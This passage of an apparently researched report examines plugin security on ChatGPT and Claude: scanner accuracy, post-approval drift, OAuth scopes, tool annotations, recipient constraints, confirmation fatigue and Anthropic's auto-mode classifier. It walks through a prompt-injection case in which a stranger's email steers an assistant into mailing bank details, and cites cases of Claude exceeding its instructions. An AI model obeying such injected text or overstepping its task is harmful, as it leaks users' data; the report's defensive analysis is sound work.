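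Shi and colleagues found the mismatches by giving a language model each tool's description and code. When they asked the model whether the two were consistent, it found only 47% of the known mismatches in a hand-labelled set of 400 real tools. When they asked instead whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about one in five of its alarms was false. Their final method asks both questions and adds a third query when the answers differ. It caught 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

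The 97% detection rate is probably too high for ordinary use. The checker had already judged half of the 400 tools inconsistent, a far larger share than among tools in general. Of the 200 it had judged consistent, it was wrong about 5. If that 2.5% error rate holds for all 15,000 or so tools that it passed, it missed around 380 mismatches, and its true detection rate is nearer 83%.

That check would still be very useful, but it needs source code. Many companies would refuse to share theirs, and even if they agreed, the platform provider would have no proof that the live server runs the code they submitted. Iqbal and colleagues recommended in 2023 that platforms host plugin code themselves, which would let a provider confirm what code is running for the plugins it is able to host.

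### What reviewers can recognize

Researchers have tested the second premise mainly for automated scanners. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve attack categories, and ran two open-source scanners on them. mcp-scan, which focuses on tool descriptions, flagged 4 servers. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the source code and configuration, caught all ten servers in three categories and none in two others. The test included no harmless servers, so it could not measure the false positive rate.

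Three studies from 2026 do give one. Sun and colleagues ran their own tool, VIPER-MCP, and two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that experts had cleared. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a test of a Cisco scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions, some of which had tampered servers. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) covers skills, using examples from sources that the one trained detector had not seen.

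| Detector | What it examines | Harmful or flawed items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model as judge | Tool descriptions and server details | 27% | 25% | Sun and colleagues |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Running server | 36% | 43% | Sun and colleagues |
| VIPER-MCP | Source code, then trial attacks | 92% | 0% | Sun and colleagues |
| Cisco, with fixed patterns | Tool lists | 15.9% | 16.3% | *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* |
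| Cisco | Skills | 2.5% | 1.1% | *MaliciousSkillBench* |
| SkillSpector | Skills | 0% | 0.6% | *MaliciousSkillBench* |
| SkillFortify | Skills | 25.3% | 49.9% | *MaliciousSkillBench* |
| Trained word-frequency classifier | Skills | 95.6% | 62.4% | *MaliciousSkillBench* |

In both tests on servers, Cisco's scanner flagged harmless items about as often as bad ones, so its flags carried almost no information. This reflects a limit on what can be learned from tool definitions more than a defect in one product. A fault in how the server's code handles a file path, for example, doesn't change the tool's description.

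VIPER-MCP did far better, partly because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers in the test. It needs the source code and takes about 15 minutes per server. It looks for particular kinds of accidental flaws, so it might not catch a developer who deliberately copied users' mail elsewhere.

The results for skills are more discouraging, because the scanner can read everything in a skill and still performs poorly. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 skills submitted to a directory are malicious. At the measured rates, SkillFortify would flag two or three of the malicious skills along with nearly 500 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner would flag about 11 harmless skills and most likely none of the malicious ones. The word-frequency classifier would catch nine or ten malicious skills, but reviewers would have to find them among more than 600 false alarms.

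Scanners seldom agree on which plugins to flag, so running several doesn't settle whether a plugin is safe. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers the public skill registry of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. At least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. *After the Party* (2026), also on OpenClaw skills, similarly found 24,148 listings with at least one flag and 446 with three. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which checks files for malware, flagged 73% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. A provider could reasonably combine such tools to decide what a person should review first, but requiring all three to agree before acting would be a mistake.

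Scanners are much more reliable on narrow questions. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one person checked 294 automated findings on MCP servers by hand and confirmed 56%. The scanner was right 79% to 93% of the time on faults with a fixed written form, such as software requirements that accept any version, but 17% to 24% of the time when the answer depended on how the program later used a value. The reviewer counted doubtful cases as errors, so these figures are on the low side.

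None of these studies tested OpenAI's or Anthropic's own scanners, or their human reviewers, who may well do better. But the reviewers have a heavy workload. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. In March alone it added 369, or about twelve a day, not counting rejected submissions and updates.

On this evidence, the second premise is true of crude cases and unproven for subtle ones. Review is likely to stop an anonymous developer, a broken tool or an openly manipulative description, but it gives little assurance against a competent developer who wants to hide something.

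### What review costs

Developers can't easily plan a launch around review. OpenAI gives no estimates of review time for new plugins or updates, declines requests to speed up review, and allows only one version of a plugin in review at a time. Anthropic lists plugins for free but has no fast track, and its review times vary with the queue. Listing plugins as Community by default probably shortens the wait for most developers, but those plugins get a shallower check.

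The test account also creates a security risk. OpenAI requires a login that works immediately, without multi-factor approval, codes sent by email or text message, or access to a private network, and the account must stay available for later reviews. The developer must therefore maintain an account with weaker protection than most companies would allow their own staff. An attacker who obtained the password would find only sample data, but could look for flaws as a logged-in user. A separate workspace and a long random password would reduce this risk.

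OpenAI does not currently accept plugins with MCP servers from projects set to EU data residency, and advises developers to create a second project with global residency. This takes many developers a few minutes, but a company that has promised its customers European storage may first need to determine what data the second project will hold.

OpenAI won't approve a plugin that mainly serves as an unofficial connection to somebody else's service. If a user's mail company has never built a plugin, an independent developer can't list one in the directory, however good it is. The ban has a sound security reason, because an intermediary would hold access tokens for many people's mailboxes. But it also lets the mail company block competing plugins for its service from the directory, and some users will connect the independent plugin as a custom one, which gets no review.

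OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude plugins that transfer money, though Anthropic can make exceptions in writing. Under this rule, a plugin can summarize a user's unpaid invoices but can't pay them. OpenAI also forbids plugins to collect protected health information, whereas Anthropic asks developers to declare whether they handle personal health data.

### Which rules serve security

One way to sort the rules is by whether breaking them could expose a user's data or cause an action the user didn't ask for. Breaking the bans on hidden instructions and password collection clearly could, as could breaking the rule that separates reading from writing.

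Some review rules clearly aren't about security. OpenAI lets plugins sell physical goods but not subscriptions or digital content, and forbids them to charge more in ChatGPT than elsewhere. Buying a newspaper subscription is no more dangerous than buying a toaster, so the first rule looks commercial. The second protects users from higher prices and keeps ChatGPT attractive as a place to shop. OpenAI also rejects trial versions, and Anthropic requires useful error messages; both of these rules are about quality.

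Several review rules have benefits beyond security. The ban on descriptions that steer the assistant toward a particular plugin keeps private text from going to the wrong developer and keeps competition between plugins fair. Excluding plugins that transfer money prevents a hijacked assistant from emptying an account, and presumably spares the provider many payment disputes.

The mixture of review criteria makes rejections hard to interpret. As of April 2026, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing tool annotations. By default, the protocol assumes the worst about a tool without annotations, so a missing annotation should make an assistant more cautious. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a provider is keeping many dangerous plugins out.

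## Changes to a plugin after approval

A developer can change most of what a reviewer saw as soon as the review is over. Drift is any change in a plugin's tools, permissions or behaviour after approval. In the mail plugin it could take four forms:

- **A changed tool definition.** The developer adds `delete_mail` or rewrites the description of `search_mail`. The platform can see this by asking the server for its tool list again.
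- **A changed permission.** The plugin starts asking for the user's address book. The old access token doesn't cover that, so the user normally has to approve it on the mail service's login screen.
- **A changed server behind an unchanged definition.** `search_mail` keeps its name, description and inputs, but the server now stores a copy of every message it returns.
- **A change of owner or address.** The developer sells the business or moves the server to another host.

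A new tool doesn't always need a new permission. If the user's token already allows deletion, a new `delete_mail` tool can start working without the user logging in again.

Shen and colleagues use the term "rug pull" for cases where a developer earns trust with a harmless plugin and then deliberately makes it harmful. They note that a compromised software dependency can have the same effect without the developer knowing. An attacker can also change a plugin gradually, in steps too small to raise an alarm.

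### How often plugins change

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* gives the most detailed figures on listed plugins. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, the company tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live on the two assistants and found changes in 931 (37%). Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the inputs of 664 tools. Connectors requested 86 new permission scopes, and 50 connectors changed the address they communicate through. Another 21 had been read-only and gained tools that can write.

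A company that approved the Dropbox connector in May had a much more powerful one by July. The connector went from 8 tools to 24, and from no permission scopes to 8. The number of tools that can write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked destructive rose from 0 to 4.

The title's figure of one change every nine minutes covers the whole catalogue. Six weeks contain 60,480 minutes, so that rate gives about 6,720 changes, an average of 2.7 for each of the 2,517 connectors, or one every 16 days. Few connectors are near that average, since 63% didn't change at all and Datadog's had 310 changes. The categories PromptArmor lists account for fewer than 4,000 changes, and it doesn't break down the rest.

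PromptArmor sells monitoring, which may explain its choice of headline. But the 37% figure may be too low. PromptArmor's charts show only 1,442 connectors in early May, so many of the 2,517 must have joined during the study and had less time to change.

Event counts are misleading in the wider MCP ecosystem too. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of the records changed. If each change hit a random server, the share changed within 30 days would be

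1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

The measured share was 11.9% because the same servers kept changing. Of the servers that Bharti observed often enough to judge, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

The September 2026 census *Same Name, Different Server* covers the same registry over a longer period. It took a snapshot of all 21,643 servers in August and compared the descriptions, software packages and remote addresses in successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. Of those 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these fields. The census classed 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name.

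"Silently" here covers every rewritten description, including a corrected spelling, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. The percentages also exclude servers with only one version, since these could not show drift. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed and 1.7% had moved to a different host.

The numbers from the census and PromptArmor's study can't be used to check each other. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census doesn't cover the new tools and changed inputs that make up most of PromptArmor's list. The servers in the census also come from a catalogue where anyone can publish, and most of them are obscure.

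### What the numbers show about harm

Most of these changes are probably ordinary product development. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents cope with changing servers, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools in its collection and withdrawn another 22.1%, which an attacker would have little reason to do. Some of PromptArmor's counts also reflect changes by the platform. ChatGPT had just introduced a field that lets a connector put general instructions into the model's context, and 283 connectors began using it.

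Some updates make a plugin safer. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two releases of GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a repository gave only a name, version 1.3 made the repository public and version 1.4 made it private. A drift monitor would correctly report a change in behaviour, but the user would be worse off with the old version.

None of these studies observed whether a change led to stolen data or an unwanted action. The census didn't report any of the 370 moves as malicious and described most as probably routine. Its search of the code of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions in tool definitions, although the fixed patterns it used would miss disguised wording. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, but this may just be because careless developers both rewrite things often and leave flaws.

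The data show that users' exposure can grow after approval. When a read-only connector gains a tool that sends messages, instructions in a stranger's email could get the model to send out the user's data through that tool, even if the developer is honest. PromptArmor's 21 cases are under 1% of the connectors it tracked, but a company may have approved those connectors because they could only read. Added instructions can also increase exposure. Aleph's connector included instructions for the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong or incomplete, and the feedback could include whatever the user was working on.

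### OpenAI's continuous review

OpenAI checks listed plugins for changed definitions after publication, in these steps:

1. The developer deploys a change to the live server.
2. OpenAI scans the server daily and compares its tools with the published definitions. The developer can also request a scan immediately.
3. If a tool has disappeared from the server, OpenAI removes it from the published list at once.
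4. If a tool is new, users don't get it until it passes automated checks.
5. If a definition has changed, the old one stays in use until the new one passes. An unfinished check doesn't count as a pass.
6. If the checks hold a change, the developer can correct it and request another scan, or appeal to the review team. Automatic updates pause during an appeal.

OpenAI gives the example of a notes plugin whose developer adds `create_note`, lets `search` accept a folder, and deletes `archive_note`. The next scan removes `archive_note` immediately. If `create_note` passes and the change to `search` doesn't, users get the new tool and the old version of `search`. The developer has to keep the server compatible with that old version while OpenAI holds the update.

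It makes sense to review deletions less closely than other changes. Removing `archive_note` may disrupt some users' work, but it gives the plugin no new capabilities, so reviewers have little to check.

OpenAI used to be stricter about plugin updates. In August 2026 a developer posting as jbrodriguez asked, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, why a small edit to a tool description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. The answer was that OpenAI kept a reviewed snapshot, so even that edit needed a new submission. Most of the ChatGPT changes in PromptArmor's study should therefore have gone through OpenAI's review, even if customers heard nothing about them. Routine updates now depend on automated checks. OpenAI hasn't published error rates for these checks, and other companies' scanners have done badly when given only tool definitions.

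Anthropic leaves more to the developer. A connector's developer can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without resubmitting anything to Anthropic. A reviewer must approve a change to the tool names shown on the directory page, but not a change to the tools themselves. In its July 2026 documentation, Anthropic also ruled out scheduled re-reviews, but the current version omits that statement. Anthropic warns users that even a Verified connector's tools can change after review. Anthropic checks packaged plugins more closely because it holds the files. It scans each new version and keeps serving the last published one until a newer one passes.

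### New behaviour behind an old definition

OpenAI stores only the tool definitions, so new server code goes live before any scan. If the change also appears in a definition, the next daily scan should find it, but the new code keeps running. For example, new code for `search` might look through archived notes whenever a call names no folder. While OpenAI holds back the new definition, the model keeps making calls in the old format, without a folder. The server answers them with the new code, so users get archived notes from an update that OpenAI hasn't approved.

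The scan cannot detect a change that leaves the definition the same, whether or not the change is malicious. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* found two releases of the standard MCP server for Git, the version-control program, that had matching definitions but handled the same call differently.

The code for a plugin's interface can also change without a new submission. OpenAI used to serve a copy stored at the time of review, but it relaxed that rule in 2026 (*Widget updates no longer require an update submission*). The sandbox still limits which addresses the new code can contact.

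OpenAI requires a developer who moves a plugin's server to a different host to submit a new plugin and go through review again. This would catch moves like the 370 in the census, but not a server that stays at the approved address and forwards every request to another company's machine.

### Four remedies compared

A provider can lock the plugin's version, so that the assistant keeps using the approved copy until someone approves a new one. It can require cryptographic signatures, which let the assistant check that a definition or program came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It can ask users for fresh consent after a change that lets the plugin do more, or let a customer's administrator block new actions. The table shows which changes each control would catch.

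| Remedy | Changed definition | Changed permission | Changed server, same definition | New owner or address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Yes | If the stored copy lists permissions | No | Address only, if stored |
| Fixed code that the provider runs | Yes | If the stored copy lists permissions | Yes | New owner can't alter the approved copy |
| Signature | If the change comes from someone without the key | Same | Only if it covers the running code, and then only for someone without the key | If the new owner or host lacks the key |
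| Fresh consent after material changes | If the change counts as material | Yes | No | Address only, if it counts as material |
| Blocking new actions | New tools only | No | No | No |

**Fixed versions.** If a platform holds only the definition fixed, developers can make many security repairs immediately, because they can correct flaws in the server's code without changing the definition. Features that need a new tool or input have to wait for approval. Under OpenAI's earlier snapshot rule, that wait could be long. In the forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer reported waiting almost two months to fix a small interface bug. An OpenAI employee attributed the delays to a major infrastructure change and later said that publication had become much faster. The thread is weak evidence of the typical wait, since developers with quick approvals had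 no reason to post.

Freezing the code at its approved version is the only remedy in the table that reliably stops a developer from changing the server behind an unchanged definition. It also delays security repairs the most, because every repair needs approval. A provider that had frozen the vulnerable server versions that Sun and colleagues found would have preserved their flaws. A faster approval route for repairs would help, but attackers would try to use it too. Emergency removal avoids the wait but makes the whole plugin unavailable.

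**Signing.** A signature adds almost no delay, because software can check it in a fraction of a second. It works well against an intruder who takes over a server but doesn't have the developer's key, but it doesn't stop a developer from signing a harmful update. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, that a signature proves who published software but not what it does. *ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension to MCP, therefore combines signed definitions with version numbers and prompts the user to approve any change. Most of the delay in that design would come from waiting for the user.

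How often users must give fresh consent depends on which changes count as material. Desktop Commander, a plugin that runs commands on the user's computer, shows why this is hard to define. One release added an input called `shell` to its command tool, which let the model choose which program interpreted the command. The update was backward compatible, since every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter may not hold for another.

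*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compares several consent rules on 604 releases of 39 public servers. The counts below cover tools that existed both before and after an update. Every rule would also have required consent for 907 new tools.

| When the user must approve again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description or inputs | 2,004 |
| Any change to the inputs | 1,197 |
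| Inputs changed so that the tool may accept something new | 645 |
| Inputs changed so that some old calls no longer work | 617 |

The last two rules prompt the user about equally often, but the last one does so for the wrong changes. It would interrupt the user over a broken call but not over `shell`. The rule proposed by Ameur and colleagues, which is based on what a tool newly accepts, produces two-thirds fewer requests than asking about every change. It also lets an update through without approval if the update only makes the tool more restrictive, as security fixes often do. When an update makes a tool accept something new, their design suspends the tool until the user answers, so a fix bundled with a new feature has to wait.

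The proposed rule would still trigger approval requests for many harmless additions, such as a limit on the number of results. It also doesn't cover descriptions, so a developer could add a hostile instruction to one without triggering a request. A provider would need to check descriptions separately. But the rule would improve on current practice. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight assistants, scanners and similar products and found none that requested approval again when a tool's inputs widened, though they couldn't determine this for two.

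**Blocking new actions.** OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting that lets administrators enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. The setting isn't available for every plugin. An administrator who had disabled new actions for Dropbox before PromptArmor's study would have kept only the original 8 tools. The setting doesn't affect tools that are already enabled, so it wouldn't have stopped changes to their descriptions or inputs.

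With new actions disabled, repairs to existing tools still go ahead, but an administrator must approve every new feature. At the average rate in PromptArmor's study, a company with 20 connectors would have had about 13 new tools to review in six weeks. A security team could manage that, but a small office would find it a nuisance. A repair can also be delayed if the developer replaces an unsafe tool with a safer one under a new name. The old tool disappears at the next scan, and users have neither tool until the administrator approves the replacement.

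Enabling only new read actions is a sensible compromise for many workplaces because users get harmless search features without delay. However, it relies on the developer to label actions correctly, and a new read-only tool can still give an injected instruction access to more private data.

None of these remedies reliably detects a sale of the developer's business. The buyer may acquire the server, the web address and the signing key together, so nothing the platform checks has to change. A provider can require developers to report a sale and can periodically re-verify their identity, but between checks it depends on the new owner to report the change.

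## Permissions and user confirmation

A company that buys the mail plugin's developer takes over every permission that users have given the plugin. Narrow permissions therefore limit the harm a new owner can do, as well as the harm from a hidden flaw or a stranger's email. Before a `send_mail` call runs, there are four separate questions to settle:

- Who is the user? The assistant's login answers this for the conversation, and the mail service's login answers it for the mailbox.
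- What may the plugin reach? The user decides this when connecting the mailbox, for example by letting the plugin read and send mail but not delete it.
- Which tools may the model call? An administrator can switch `send_mail` off even if the plugin has permission to send.
- May this particular call go ahead? This concerns one message to one recipient.

The invoice attack passes the first three checks because the user owns the mailbox, gave the plugin permission to send, and left `send_mail` switched on. Only a check on the specific `send_mail` call can stop the theft.

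GitHub Security Lab describes a chat system that let a user run any tool on the server by supplying the tool's ID. The system didn't check whether the user had permission to use the tool, and it attached its own stored token to the call. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) concerns a related mistake, the assumption that a model can call only the tools it is offered. Leaving `send_mail` out of the model's context isn't enough, because the model can still write a call to it. The platform's software also has to compare each call with the list of permitted tools.

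### OAuth scopes and tokens

OAuth handles the second question. For the mail plugin, it works like this:

1. The user chooses to connect the mailbox, and the assistant opens the mail service's own login page.
2. The page lists the scopes that the plugin wants, such as reading mail and sending mail.
3. If the user agrees, the mail service issues a token that carries those permissions.
4. The platform attaches the token to later calls, and the mail service refuses anything outside the scopes.

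OpenAI stores an encrypted, long-lived refresh token and uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens. It keeps each access token in memory during a call and discards it almost immediately afterwards. Neither kind of token enters the model's context. Anthropic keeps tokens for remote connectors in an encrypted vault and deletes them when the user disconnects.

Withholding a scope is one of the strongest limits available, because the mail service enforces it. But Claude may request more scopes than the task needs. It requests the scopes that a connector lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests those published by the connector's login server, which Anthropic warns may be broader than the connector needs. If a developer forgets to list scopes, Claude could end up with permission to delete mail. Companies that connect staff through their own identity system can avoid this,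 because administrators choose which scopes Claude may request, according to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*.

A valid token doesn't show that the user wanted a particular action. A scope names a type of action, not its recipient or purpose. A user might have approved sending messages in March with replies to colleagues in mind, but the same permission covers a message to a stranger in November. Choosing a stricter setting in the assistant doesn't withdraw the permission either. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing when ChatGPT asks for confirmation doesn't remove access already granted.

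### How labels decide when to ask

Assistants rely partly on annotations to decide which calls need confirmation. Three matter most here. `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool doesn't modify anything. `destructiveHint` is true if its changes may delete, overwrite or be impossible to reverse. `openWorldHint` is true if the tool deals with public or open-ended things, such as web pages or arbitrary recipients. Under OpenAI's rules for its directory, the labels in the invoice example would be:

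| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail`, `read_mail` | true | false | false is acceptable |
| `create_note`, in a private notebook | false | false | false is acceptable |
| `send_mail`, to any address | false | true | true |

The last column is hard to fill in for mail. OpenAI allows "false" for a tool confined to a private account, such as a mailbox. However, the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest using `openWorldHint` to decide which results to check for untrusted content. For that purpose, `read_mail` should be "true", because anyone who knows the address can send text to the mailbox.

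According to Anthropic's checklist for developers, Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user to confirm each call, but it always asks before running destructive ones. Claude could therefore search the mailbox and read all six messages without interrupting the user, then ask before calling `send_mail`. Anthropic wants `destructiveHint` on tools that "modify or delete data", while OpenAI exempts changes that only add something, so a developer listing the notes plugin in both directories may be unsure how to label `create_note`.

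The greater weakness is that the safeguard depends on the developer's own label. A developer who marks `send_mail` as read-only removes the prompt that would have shown the user a stranger's address as the recipient. Even honest developers have some reason to choose the lenient label when unsure, because prompts annoy customers. Review catches some false labels, but not those on custom plugins.

Basil Hosmer, who took part in the protocol's original discussion, argued that assistants should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. A provider could adopt a milder rule and follow annotations from unreviewed servers when they add a prompt, but ignore them when they remove one. This is because a tool falsely marked destructive causes an unnecessary prompt, while a tool falsely marked read-only runs without a prompt the user needed. Under this rule, users would see a prompt for every search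 on their company's own server, unless an administrator could mark that server as trusted.

Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. `read_mail` and `send_mail` can both be labeled correctly and still make data theft possible when used together, so some platforms also apply automatic rules based on where data came from.

### Administrators' controls

Administrators can remove a dangerous tool so that users never have to judge a confirmation prompt for it. In ChatGPT Business, administrators enable or disable an app for the whole workspace. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, they can also limit an app to particular roles, for example by giving only the finance team the mail plugin. Each app has separate switches for read and write actions, and administrators can choose individual actions within either group. A company that wants only invoice summaries can turn off write actions,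 which makes `send_mail` unavailable to the model.

Claude has similar controls. An owner adds a connector and chooses which groups get it, and each member then connects their own account. Anthropic says the owner can set write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". On the Enterprise plan, custom roles can only narrow the organization-wide policy, so a mistake in one role can't give its members more access than the organization allows.

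Blocking a tool doesn't always block access to its data. ChatGPT can keep a synced, searchable index of a company's files, and OpenAI warns that restricting an app's direct actions may not restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from the index. ChatGPT's controls on custom connectors also don't directly govern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when people use it from the command line or a code editor. An administrator who turns off a connector in ChatGPT has to check Codex separately.

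Claimed domains address the first of the four questions. A company claims its email domain by proving ownership to OpenAI. If an employee then tries to connect the company's SharePoint files to a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI checks the email domain of the SharePoint login against the list of claimed domains and rejects the connection. This keeps company data out of workspaces that the company doesn't manage. It doesn't protect against a hostile email inside an approved workspace or stop the employee from connecting the files to another company's assistant.

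### Parameter constraints

Turning off `send_mail` is a heavy price for a team that needs to send mail. With a parameter constraint, an Enterprise administrator leaves the tool on and limits what the model can put into its inputs. OpenAI's own example restricts the recipients of `send_mail` to an approved domain. For an invented company, the rule and its effects might look like this:

```
Rule: send_mail.to must end in @ourfirm.example

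to: verify@invoice-check.example     blocked (the stranger)
to: accounts@paper-supply.example    blocked (a real supplier)
to: maria@ourfirm.example            allowed
```

The rule blocks the first call, which is the attempted theft, however persuasive the stranger's email was and whatever the user would have clicked. The platform only has to compare an address with a pattern, so it doesn't need to detect the injection.

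The second call comes from a legitimate request. The user noticed that an invoice charges for 40 boxes of paper instead of 4 and asked the assistant to tell the supplier. The rule blocks this email as well as the theft because both go to outside addresses. ChatGPT can explain the restriction because the model receives the constraints before it writes a call. The user then has to send the email by hand or ask the administrator to allow the supplier.

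Each exception makes some attacks possible again. If the administrator allows the supplier's domain, an attacker who takes over the supplier's mailbox can receive the bank details there. If the supplier uses a free mail service, allowing the whole domain would permit mail to anyone with an account on it, so the administrator should allow only the supplier's address. The rule also has to cover every field that can hold a recipient. If `send_mail` has a `cc` field and the rule checks only `to`, the stranger's email could instruct the model to use `cc`.

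OpenAI also suggests limiting email search to messages from approved senders. In the example, this could keep the stranger's message from reaching the model. It would also block the first invoice each new supplier sends, which is a bigger problem for an invoice assistant than for one that only summarizes messages from colleagues.

The recipient rule is well worth having for a company whose assistant mostly writes to employees. A sales team would need so many exceptions that a check on each message might work better. The rule isn't available to a freelancer with a personal account.

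### When ChatGPT asks for confirmation

OpenAI's June 2026 white paper is inconsistent about how often users have to confirm an action. It says that ChatGPT "requires user confirmation before execution" for external write actions, and that writes through custom apps are designed to always require it. But it also describes settings under which ChatGPT prompts for confirmation only before important or sensitive actions, or allows broader use of apps subject to OpenAI's other protections.

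The product's settings match the second description. In July 2026, the choices for a workspace could include "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask", according to OpenAI. By September the names had changed. The Dutch edition of the same help page, OpenAI's *Beheerdersinstellingen, beveiliging en naleving voor plugins en apps*, lists these:

- "Always ask" prompts before reading or changing anything.
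- "Allow read actions" prompts only before changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail outright.
- "Allow all actions", where an app supports it, lets ChatGPT act without further prompts.

Workspace agents, which companies set up in ChatGPT for recurring jobs, follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that write actions need human approval by default, but that the agent's author can configure this.

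The white paper probably describes a default as though it were a fixed rule. A company that reads it during a security review could wrongly conclude that no email can be sent unless a user clicks to confirm it. The company should check each app's setting and test it with a harmless message.

### Is a click a safeguard?

A confirmation prompt can stop the invoice attack only if it shows the stranger's address and the user reads it and realizes that something is wrong. The best public evidence on whether users do this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks before running commands or modifying files.

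Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026. Neither rate proves that users weren't paying attention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 prompts if 97 concerned harmless commands.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence of prompt fatigue.

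The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated alternative the default. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher for a confirmation click to be a reliable defence.

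People's behaviour outside the study is consistent with fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but a user may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, without having noticed any danger.

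An email assistant would probably produce fewer prompts than a coding agent, and most people find an email address easier to judge than a shell command. Both differences favour user confirmation. But the stranger chose an address that looks suitable for verifying invoices, and a busy user who has just asked about invoices might well approve it. None of these sources reports a comparable experiment on prompts for mail plugins, so 13.6% is only a rough guide.

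Confirmation prompts are most useful when they are rare and show the details the user needs to judge the action. For `send_mail`, those details are the full address, the full text and, ideally, a note if the user has never written to this person. A prompt before every search would train the user to approve prompts without reading them, including the important ones.

### What replaced the prompts

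Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a classifier model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The rule that destructive tools always prompt the user therefore seems to hold only where someone has kept manual approval. Hartherz similarly notes in *Claude*, a developer's short guide to read-only access, that "Needs approval" amounts to permission in auto mode, so an administrator who wants certainty should choose "Blocked".

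Anthropic describes the original design for Claude Code in these steps:

1. Actions on a fixed safe list, such as reading files, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project.
2. A fast first stage judges everything else, including calls to outside tools, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.
4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the user back in.

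The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or Claude's own explanations. In the invoice example, its input would be a request to summarize invoices, followed by an attempt to send bank details to an outside address, which looks wrong because it doesn't fit the request. The input would not include the stranger's paragraph, so that text couldn't directly influence the classifier.

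In the study with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, so human confirmation would have added little to auto mode's classifier for commands of this kind.

In a harder test, Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Asking the assistant to "deal with" the invoices risks the same mistake, because a message about bank details could seem to be part of the task.

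The classifier also interrupts far less than a prompt does. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Among sessions in ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

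All these figures come from coding, as Anthropic notes for the August results, but two months later it extended auto mode to most of its apps. It used the findings from its Claude Code tests to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published numbers don't measure how often the classifier would miss a bad `send_mail` call or block a good one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and concedes that someone who carefully checks every action may be worse off switching to auto mode.

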